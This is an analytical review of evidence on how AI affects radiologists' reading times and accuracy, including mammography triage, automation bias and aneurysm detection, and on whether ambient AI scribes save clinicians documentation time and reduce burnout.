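Comparisons like these mix up speed with difficulty and skill. Hard scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, and experts are often both quicker and more accurate, so errors can go with slow readings even if haste is dangerous. In a 2019 review described in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Muroff and Berlin found no credible link between speed and accuracy. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, concluded that the evidence was too thin to set limits, and warned that unscientific limits could do more harm than having no limits.

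### Sixteen seconds for a normal mammogram

In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

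The software tagged 56.7% of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the case. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms unsuspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. Radiologists saw no AI result for the other mammograms.

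Median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those without a result and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others.

These figures don't establish that the tag halved the reading time, or even that the AI saved any time. Eisemann and colleagues could time only the radiologists who used Vara's viewing software, so nobody knows how long the same mammograms would have taken without it. Normal mammograms are also quicker to read, whether or not they are tagged.

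The Korean hospital study described earlier, which showed radiologists the AI's results for two months and hid them for two, gives an idea of how much this matters. Radiologists read chest X-rays that the AI classified as normal about eight seconds faster than the others when they could see its results, and about five seconds faster when they couldn't. About two-thirds of the eight-second difference was therefore present even with the results hidden. The share could be quite different for mammograms, and PRAIM has no data on it.

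The German radiologists also chose for each mammogram whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in Vara's viewer, which could show them one after another for faster reading, and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. Reading easy cases in a batch may itself save time. The times for the other mammograms are biased too, because they leave out those that radiologists preferred to read in their usual viewer.

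The 99 seconds are long by design, since the radiologist has already finished one reading when the warning appears. If each of the 2,233 warnings added 69 seconds, the difference between 30 and 99, they took about 43 hours in total. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for about every 13 minutes of extra reading. These diagnoses made the extra time worthwhile, although a department that judged the software only by speed would want to switch the warnings off.

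Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, after adjusting for which radiologists read the mammograms and for the AI's result. Radiologists also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous.

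The tag could still have made radiologists less watchful, and the raw counts contain a hint of this:

| Mammograms tagged normal | Read with Vara's viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists found cancers in mammograms tagged normal about half as often when at least one of them used Vara's viewer. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. But these radiologists sent just as many mammograms to the consensus conference, where colleagues discuss doubtful cases, so they don't seem to have accepted every normal tag. They may also have chosen the least worrying mammograms to read in Vara's viewer.

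Even if the tag caused the whole gap, it would have led to about 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net. Cancers that every radiologist overlooked will show up only in the follow-up, which takes two to three years.

### Fewer readings, but how many fewer hours?

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They put the reduction in reading workload at 56.7%.

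It is a 56.7% reduction in the number of readings. In 100 mammograms, about 57 would have the tag and take 39 seconds each, and 43 would take 67 seconds each:

- Mammograms tagged normal: 56.7 × 39 = 2,211 seconds
- All others: 43.3 × 67 = 2,901 seconds
- Share of the time that skipping the tagged ones would remove: 2,211 ÷ 5,112 = 43%

Reading time would fall by 43%, less than the number of readings, because the software removes the quickest ones. Eisemann and colleagues also report 43%, but they were comparing the time to read a normal-tagged mammogram with the time to read any other. The saving here is relative to radiologists who already see the tags, and the saving relative to radiologists working without AI is unknown.

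Even 43% may be too high. Half of the normal-tagged readings took 16 seconds or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 62 seconds to give a mean of 39. That is a long time for an easy mammogram, and interruptions such as phone calls probably account for some of it. If interruptions added 15 seconds to the average reading of either kind, the averages without them would be 24 and 52 seconds, and skipping the tagged mammograms would save 38%.

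In a later prospective study of 31,301 women, a Spanish team, Elías-Cabot and colleagues, tested leaving low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

The number of readings is a less misleading measure in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Mammography AI Leads to 29 Percent Increase in Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a 44% reduction.

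That is 48,444 fewer readings for about 53,000 women, so roughly nine in ten women had one fewer reading. The AI therefore removed many ordinary readings as well as the easiest ones. At the German reading times, cutting readings by 44% would cut reading hours by about 43%, assuming the remaining readings took no longer than before.

Nobody has published timings that would test this assumption. Radiologists in the AI group had marks to check, and they may have taken more care when they knew no colleague would read the mammogram after them. But each remaining reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel the saving, so a substantial saving is very likely.

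The number of hours saved is much less certain than the percentage. Health Imaging reports that in the trial's first results, from 2023, AI saved about five months of a radiologist's time reading mammograms from 40,000 women. The researchers based this on an estimate that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that rate, the saving in the final results would be about 970 hours, but at the German reading times it would be about 670.

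*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, which are about diagnostic quality. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years, and they include cancers that radiologists overlooked. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI may therefore reduce interval cancers, and a large increase is unlikely. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

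Other reports present a fall in the number of readings as a fall in reading time. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes an evaluation with data from London screening services, in which the number of human readings fell from 288,616 to 195,983. The article calls this a 32.1% reduction in "time spent reading", but 32.1% is the fall in the number of readings. It also compares the 17.7 minutes the AI took to complete a reading with 2.08 days for the first human reader, nearly all of which must have been waiting time.

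### Chest X-rays with the AI switched on and off

In the Korean hospital study, *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds with AI, and the whole gain came from X-rays on which the AI found nothing. Some of the gain came from easier X-rays, since the AI found something on 37.4% of X-rays in the months when radiologists could see its results and on 44.5% in the other months. The radiologists could see the AI's scores in the worklist, and the researchers suspect that some picked the easy X-rays. If the share had been the same in both periods, the reduction would have been about 1.2 seconds instead of 1.5. The researchers also excluded the slowest 12% of readings, which removes interrupted readings but also any in which the AI's results led to a long search.

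The study measured reading time but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether radiologists read AI-negative X-rays 2.2 seconds faster because they hesitated less or because they looked less. Readings took 11 to 13 seconds, so two seconds could be a noticeable part of the search.

The health-screening study from the first section, *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, found the opposite pattern. The median reading time was five seconds longer in August 2020, with the software, than in November 2019, before it arrived. The paper reports that the AI added 0.2 seconds to normal X-rays and took 0.2 seconds off abnormal ones, which can't be right if the median rose by five seconds. The numbers make sense if they are on a logarithmic scale, like the model described in the section on reader studies. In that case, normal X-rays took about 22%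 longer with AI, and abnormal ones about 15% less time.

The same company's software slowed radiologists down on normal X-rays in one study and sped them up in the other. The way the results were displayed may explain this. At the screening centres, the AI's result was a separate image that radiologists had to look at, and more than half of its flags were on X-rays that the radiologist considered normal. At the hospital, a low score in the worklist could reassure radiologists before they opened the X-ray. The pandemic may also have made radiologists more careful in August 2020.

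### Cancers that the AI missed

To test whether AI makes radiologists search less, researchers have to show them cancers that the AI has missed. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. While cameras tracked their eyes, the readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from Lunit's software.

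The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI was often wrong:

| AI result | Mammograms | Readers without AI | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | 71% sensitivity | 39% sensitivity |
| Marked a healthy breast | 14 | 21% specificity | 39% specificity |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 26 | | |
| Correctly marked nothing | 6 | | |

With AI assistance, the median reader found fewer than four in ten of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with seven in ten without it. For these cancers, readers also made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), at 0.44 per second, down from 0.47.

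AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the median reading time was 25 seconds with no AI marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Both figures come from the session with AI, so they show that marks take time to check but don't show that AI lengthened the readings overall. The 25-second readings are more worrying, because only six mammograms were healthy breasts without marks. If the AI also left the 14 missed cancers unmarked, most of the quick readings were of women with cancer.

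Automation bias may not explain all of the large fall from 71% to 39%. The readers also became more accurate on healthy breasts that the AI had marked, which is odd if they were simply following the AI. In one example, six of the ten readers wanted to recall a healthy woman without AI, and only two did after the AI had marked her mammogram with low suspicion scores. The readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session, perhaps because low scores reassured them or because they had seen the mammograms before. This would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. A drop in sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI had marked would support this explanation.

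The change in eye movements is also small, at 0.03 fixations per second, or less than one fixation in a 25-second reading. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Accounts of the shorter fixations differ. Taib and colleagues' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, link them to the healthy breasts that the AI had marked, while AuntMinnie links them to the missed cancers.

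In practice, the harm depends on how many cancers the AI misses. In the experiment it missed 14 of 40. If it missed 10% of cancers in a screening programme, and radiologists' sensitivity for those cancers fell by 32 percentage points, overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points. AI would have to raise sensitivity for the other 90% by 3.6 points to make up for it. If the AI missed 20%, the gain would have to be 8 points. In MASAI, overall sensitivity rose by 6.7 points, so the gains outweighed any losses of this kind.

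Radiologists also follow wrong suggestions about how suspicious a finding is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Real software may be wrong much less often, but radiologists would probably also trust it more.

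### Brain aneurysms and false alarms

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and bleed. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested how false alarms from AI affect the search for aneurysms on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Nine radiologists in Munich each read 20 scans with and without AI. They read half of the scans with AI in each session, so practice can't explain a difference, unlike in the mammography experiment. Half of the scans had a false-positive AI mark, which the readers didn't know.

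| Readers | Time without AI (s) | Time with AI (s) | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228 | 164 | 0.69, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.66 |
| Moderately experienced | 157 | 126 | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.70, 0.79 |
| Very experienced | 154 | 118 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.88, 0.94 |
| All | 179 | 136 | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.79, 0.79 |

Readers at every experience level were faster with AI, by 24% overall. Inexperienced readers saved the most time and found many more aneurysms. Their specificity fell, but with a p-value of 0.20, that drop on its own could easily be due to chance.

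The readers' answers about the false marks are more convincing. Without AI, the inexperienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that there was no aneurysm at these places. With the false mark, they were certain in seven (p = 0.002). They recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the mark and nine times without it. The most experienced readers were certain 19 times both with and without the mark.

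Automation bias therefore doesn't always come from hurrying, as the inexperienced readers were both faster and more suspicious. The readers had to look at the AI's marks before the original images, so they could go straight to the marked spot and spend less time on the rest of the arteries. Some of the time they saved will be spent on follow-up scans. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 16% of patients would have a false alarm in practice. At the experiment's rate of 12 extra scans for every 30 false marks, inexperienced readers would recommend about 65 extra MRI scans per 1,000 patients.

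Kim and colleagues didn't test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. Every scan had at least one mark, and a reader could score well on sensitivity by accepting every mark. The readers had also seen five correct examples beforehand, to build trust. Many assumed that the software must be very sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. Some warned that it encourages complacency, and two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a mark they didn't believe in.

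### Sensible attention or automation bias?

Defenders of AI can reply that radiologists should spend less time on scans that are almost certainly normal, and the German figures support this. Mammograms tagged normal took up 43% of the reading time, by the calculation above, but contained only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found (1.6%). Radiologists would probably find more cancers if they spent some of that time on the other mammograms.

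AI can also help radiologists read mammograms more accurately while searching less of the breast. In an eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better. Reading time hardly changed, at 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it.

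Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, timed 17 radiologists reading 500 mammograms in a study in Singapore. With AI, the radiologists saved 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with it. Residents also found more cancers, and no group's specificity fell. We would expect these results if AI made the decisions easier, but the radiologists always read without AI first, so practice may explain part of the time saved.

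But these averages can hide the harm. Good software is usually right, so a radiologist who trusted it blindly would also look accurate on most sets of mammograms. The sets also contain a much higher share of cancers than screening does, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard points out that people miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes laboratory experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced this problem and inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers.

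In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, radiologists found the abnormality sooner when the AI drew a box around it, but they looked at more of the lungs and took longer overall.

Neither reading time nor eye movements can therefore settle the question without a count of what radiologists missed. These measurements would separate the two explanations:

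| Measurement | Sensible use of attention | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed, read with its result shown and hidden | Radiologists find them about equally often | They find fewer when they can see the result |
| Eye movements on those cancers | Radiologists search less of the healthy tissue but still stop at the cancer | They never look at it, or look and dismiss it |
| Time spent when the AI is wrong | Radiologists slow down when something looks suspicious | They finish as quickly as when it is right |
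| The same tests after a year of use | Results stay the same | More misses as trust grows |

There is a little evidence on reading times when the AI is wrong. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which mammogram readings took 79 seconds on average, but 89 seconds when the AI was wrong and the radiologist still got the answer right. Rejecting a wrong suggestion seems to take extra time. If a tool makes all readings faster, including those where it is wrong, this would be a warning sign that radiologists may be accepting its errors.

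It also matters when radiologists see the AI's output. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to form their own opinion first (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). The German safety net enforces this order, but radiologists see the normal tag before they open the mammogram. Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's output takes longer, as the studies of second reading showed, and the tag probably saves time partly because it comes first.

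Lowering the AI's threshold makes it miss fewer cancers but also produce more false marks. Taib's team recommends keeping missed cancers to a minimum because readers were good at dismissing false marks, but they also found that readings took longer when there were more marks. A department that wants both speed and safety has to choose how many false marks it will accept for each additional cancer the software detects.

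A screening trial could in principle measure the effect of the tag directly by randomly hiding it for half of the women. But cancers in normal-tagged mammograms are so rare that the trial would need more than 700,000 women. That would give roughly 200,000 normal-tagged mammograms in each group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.3 to about 1.2 cancers found per 10,000.

A much cheaper option would be to slip old mammograms with cancers that the AI missed into radiologists' worklists, sometimes with the AI's result and sometimes without. Detecting a drop as large as the one in Taib's experiment would take about 35 readings in each condition, and detecting a drop of ten percentage points would take about 350. The numbers would have to be somewhat higher in practice, because readings by the same radiologist or of the same mammogram are not independent.

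## AI note-taking in outpatient clinics

The time a clinic doctor spends on a note is harder to measure than the time a radiologist spends reading a scan, because the doctor may write the note while the patient is talking, between appointments or at home in the evening. Researchers usually estimate the time from the hospital's audit log, and many also ask the clinicians. In studies of ambient scribes, the two methods often produce different estimates.

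### From conversation to signed note

The clinician tells the patient about the tool and starts recording, often on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model rewrites it as a clinical note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes the steps at Stanford, which uses Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Within minutes after the recording ends, the software fills in the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The clinician edits the draft, attests to having reviewed it and signs.

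An AI scribe can save typing during the visit and writing afterwards. The accounting rule from the first section also includes the time the clinician spends starting the recording and reading, correcting and often shortening the draft. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family physicians, reports that they phrased some of what they said for the scribe's benefit as well as the patient's, and spent "nontrivial time" afterwards tidying the output.

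AI scribes can also make notes longer. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study that found modest time savings but longer notes. Every clinician who later opens the record has more to read, and a study that times only the note's author doesn't count that extra reading.

### Two randomised trials

In a two-month trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes.

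*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a 24-week trial with 66 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Wisconsin's health system. All began without the AI scribe, Abridge, and three randomly chosen groups received it six weeks apart. This stepped-wedge design compares clinicians with their own earlier weeks and with colleagues still waiting for the scribe. The main estimates in the last column come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

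| Change with the scribe (95% interval) | DAX Copilot, UCLA | Nabla, UCLA | Abridge, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits or notes with the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% | 71% (median) |
| Logged time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) | −22 min a day (−33 to −10) |
| Logged work after hours | | | −30 min a day (−54 to −5) |
| Task load, 0 to 400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) | |
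| Exhaustion or burnout score | −0.32 on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.23 on a scale of 0 to 4 | −0.44 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The task-load score comes from a four-item questionnaire adapted from NASA-TLX. Gong and colleagues describe the fall in task load as significant for both UCLA products, but the interval for Nabla just includes zero.

Only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time at UCLA, but this doesn't establish that it is the better product. The two products' time savings differed by 7.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about four points if the three groups were equally variable, so the difference is borderline statistically significant.

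The after-hours result from Wisconsin is sensitive to extreme values. When Afshar and Baumann left out the highest 3% of daily observations, the saving fell from 30 minutes a day to 11, and its interval reached zero. They attribute these extreme values to converting each day's figures to an eight-hour workday. For example, a clinician who has one hour of appointments on a Friday and spends 90 minutes on records that evening would be counted as doing 12 hours of after-hours work. The saving in note time barely changed when they removed the extreme values.

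In *First RCTs of AI Scribing Tech on Clinician Outcomes*, Karandeep Singh puts the time savings in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day. A smaller trial, *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), gave DAX Copilot to 25 volunteer clinicians for three months while 20 others kept their usual methods. If these clinicians varied as much as UCLA's, the margin of error on a change in note time would be about ±15 percentage points, so the trial could detect only a large effect.

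Pooling more studies has not settled whether AI scribes reduce documentation time. Gong and colleagues estimate a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61.

### Being given a scribe and using one

Both trials used intention-to-treat analysis, which compares clinicians by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the scribe. This estimates the effect a hospital can expect from handing out licences. It also keeps the groups comparable, because keen and reluctant users stay in their randomly assigned groups.

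The average saving across all visits is less informative about visits in which the clinician turns the scribe on. UCLA physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If those visits account for the entire 9.5% saving, note time in them fell by about 32% (9.5 ÷ 0.295). The same calculation for Wisconsin gives a saving of about 31 minutes a day at full use, compared with the 22 minutes measured. Applying these figures to all visits assumes that clinicians would have saved as much time in the visits where they left the scribe off, but they may have left it off because they expected it to do badly.

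Comparing users directly with non-users is riskier. In the Stanford emergency department, doctors decided patient by patient whether to use the scribe. The comparison group included the visits where they chose not to use it and all visits with other doctors. This creates the same selection problem as the optional report drafts at Northwestern.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who received an AI scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic centres. A difference-in-differences analysis estimated a saving of 16.0 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments, or about 10%. This study also has a self-selection problem, here at the level of clinicians, because eligible clinicians opted in at four of the five centres.

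Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, and the other adopters saved 10. The heavy users already saw more patients (30.2 visits a week against 27.4) and spent longer on notes (2.85 hours against 2.61 per eight hours of appointments). They had more time to save, so getting light users to record more visits wouldn't necessarily nearly triple their savings. Of all adopters, 32% were known to be heavy users.

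In the before-and-after averages, documentation time fell by about seven minutes among adopters and rose by about seven among the others. The averages understate the adopters' fall, because the "after" period at each centre starts when its first clinician received a scribe, before some adopters had one. Still, a good part of the published saving comes from the increase among the others, and that part counts as a saving only if the adopters' documentation time would also have risen without the scribe.

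### How clicks become minutes

Electronic health record software turns an audit log into minutes by adding up the gaps between clicks and keystrokes and assigning them to activities, such as notes or messages, based on what is on screen. It also needs an idle cut-off, the length beyond which a gap no longer counts as work.

The cut-off matters a lot for scribes, because they replace typing with reading, and reading produces few clicks. This example uses invented numbers:

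| | Typing a note | Correcting an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and clicking | 240 s | 60 s |
| Reading, in four pauses of 30 seconds | 0 s | 120 s |
| **Real time** | **240 s** | **180 s** |
| Logged time if each pause counts for at most 5 seconds | 240 s | 80 s |
| Logged time if each pause counts for at most 60 seconds | 240 s | 180 s |

The real saving is 25%, but a log with the five-second cut-off would show 67%. A long cut-off could also exaggerate the saving. If the cut-off is five minutes and the doctor leaves the note open during a four-minute conversation with the patient, the log counts the conversation as note-writing. A doctor with a scribe is less likely to have the note open at that point.

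Researchers also define after-hours work differently. Rotenstein and colleagues counted any time in the record outside a clinician's scheduled hours. In a Massachusetts study of another scribe programme, after-hours work meant 5:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. on weekdays, plus weekends and holidays, according to I.M. Matters (2025). A doctor who ends a weekday clinic at noon and finishes the notes at 2 p.m. has worked after hours only by the first definition.

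Estimates of documentation time depend on how it is defined. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* cites studies suggesting that clinicians spend two hours documenting for every hour with patients. Rotenstein and colleagues cite 2.3 hours for every eight hours of patient care, about a seventh as much. The higher figure is probably the ratio of all computer and desk work to face-to-face time alone.

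Logs don't record what doctors do away from the keyboard, so some researchers send observers. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), five trained observers timed nine clinicians at Singapore General Hospital during 169 consultations. The clinicians had already used the hospital's own scribe, which runs on an OpenAI model.

| Average per consultation | Without the scribe | With the scribe |
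|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 5.3 min | 4.5 min |
| Length of consultation | 11.5 min | 10.9 min |
| All work on the patient, including before and after | 13.7 min | 13.2 min |
| Share of time in eye contact | 69.6% | 77.1% |

The changes in documentation and eye contact were statistically significant, but the other two were not. Based on the averages, time without eye contact fell from about three and a half minutes per consultation to two and a half. An audit log would have recorded the small saving in note time but not the increase in eye contact. The observers could not be blinded to whether the scribe was in use, and clinicians may look at patients more when someone is recording eye contact.

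van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, also used direct observation, with 12 Dutch family doctors and trainees over 535 consultations. Documentation time fell there too, but all the doctors used the scribe after the baseline days, and for only two days.

### What clinicians feel and what the log shows

At UCLA, DAX Copilot users saved almost no time according to the logs, but their task load and exhaustion fell at least as much as those of Nabla users, who did save time. The logged time savings therefore probably do not explain most of the improvement, although the confidence intervals are wide and saving time may still matter.

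The ten participants interviewed after the Wisconsin trial described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe, although the log showed a reduction of uncertain size. All ten used the software in most or nearly all of their visits, so they are not typical of the 66 participants.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a wider gap between logged and self-reported time savings. According to the log, clinicians saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. In the survey, most said they saved hours per week on record-keeping outside clinic. The survey covered all participants, while the log analysis covered only the 45 of 79 who used the scribe heavily, so the log should if anything show the larger saving. Part of the gap may arise because the log measured only time spent writing notes and the survey asked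 about all after-hours work. Burnout did not change significantly.

Clinicians' impressions could differ from the log because AI note-taking can make work easier without saving much time. Clinicians may no longer have to type while listening, and they don't have to remember the details of six patients until lunchtime. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed physicians were mostly positive about the effect on time pressure and mental effort but mostly negative about the notes, which they found too long and in need of editing.

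Inaccurate memory may also contribute, as with the radiologists who estimated their own times in the Nvidia study, but it is a weaker explanation. Researchers could check by asking clinicians each morning to estimate how long they worked the previous evening and comparing the estimates with the log.

Clinicians' hope for the tool is the hardest explanation to rule out, because they always know whether a scribe is writing their notes. The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians willing to use the technology, and UCLA's control group knew that colleagues had been given the tool when they had not. Either could widen the gap in survey scores. However, Afshar and Baumann found that the effect on burnout did not vary over time, whereas enthusiasm for a new tool would presumably fade over the 18 weeks that the first group had it.

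Surveys without a control group are much weaker evidence. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe at several health systems. That is a fall of about a quarter, much smaller than the study's figure of "74% lower odds" might suggest. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, if clinicians sign up to use a scribe when their work is at its worst. In a pilot at Emory Healthcare, only 11% of the 557 users answered the survey, and Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports that the researchers think enthusiastic users are probably over-represented.

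Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, senior author on the five-centre study, told RheumNow that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout found in other studies.

### An earlier case: drafted replies to patients

The same pattern appeared in 2024, when hospitals began using language models to draft replies to patients' messages. Two studies in *JAMA Network Open* are often cited together to show that clinicians spent longer reading but felt less burdened, though the two findings come from different hospitals.

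At the University of California, San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to AI-drafted replies spent 21.8% longer reading messages, wrote replies that were 17.9% longer and saved no significant time on replying. The extra reading time is to be expected, because the physicians had to read the draft as well as the message. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians, who used the drafts for about 20% of replies on average. Their reading and writing times did not change, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the drafts themselves or the clinicians' hopes for them lowered the scores.

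### Errors and omissions in the notes

The UCLA physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" (2.7 to 2.8 on a five-point scale). The trial recorded one mild adverse event. But as with radiology drafts, physicians may not notice everything that is missing from the notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, looked directly for errors in 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations. Most of the consultations were recordings of doctors with actors or existing American test material, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and two models from different companies tried to refute each one. A third model settled disagreements.

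After this process, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. The errors were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented patient details. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that never took place, in notes of telephone consultations. In another consultation, the note recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates in a real clinic. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained a confirmed error.

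A clinician who saw 20 patients a day would therefore have about five or six faulty notes to catch. The individual findings seem reliable, since a physician on the team agreed with 20 of a sample of 21, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 they reviewed.

Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on what counted as one. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict reviewing instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Doctors' notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes.

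In a review of 7,966 of the Wisconsin notes, the average scores were 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. A language model assigned the scores, so they too depend on the instructions it was given.

### Patients, extra visits or home

The five-centre study gives the best idea of where the saved minutes went. Per eight hours of appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer in the health record overall. The difference of 2.6 minutes presumably went to other work in the record, which Rotenstein and colleagues suggest was checking notes, answering patients' messages and reviewing test results.

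On average, time in the record outside scheduled hours fell by 3.1 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The remaining ten or so of the 13.4 minutes came from the working day. The scribe may reduce after-hours work more for some groups. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about 20 minutes of after-hours work, while fully qualified physicians saved none.

Adopters also delivered 0.49 more visits per week than expected, although average visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 a week among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. A clinician with three full clinic days would save about 48 minutes of documentation a week, and an extra half-visit would take up only part of that time. The centres did not require clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe. The extra billing came to $167 per clinician per month.

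Clinicians may have spent much of the remaining time with the patients already in the room, which would fit the Singapore observations, but nobody has measured this at the five centres.

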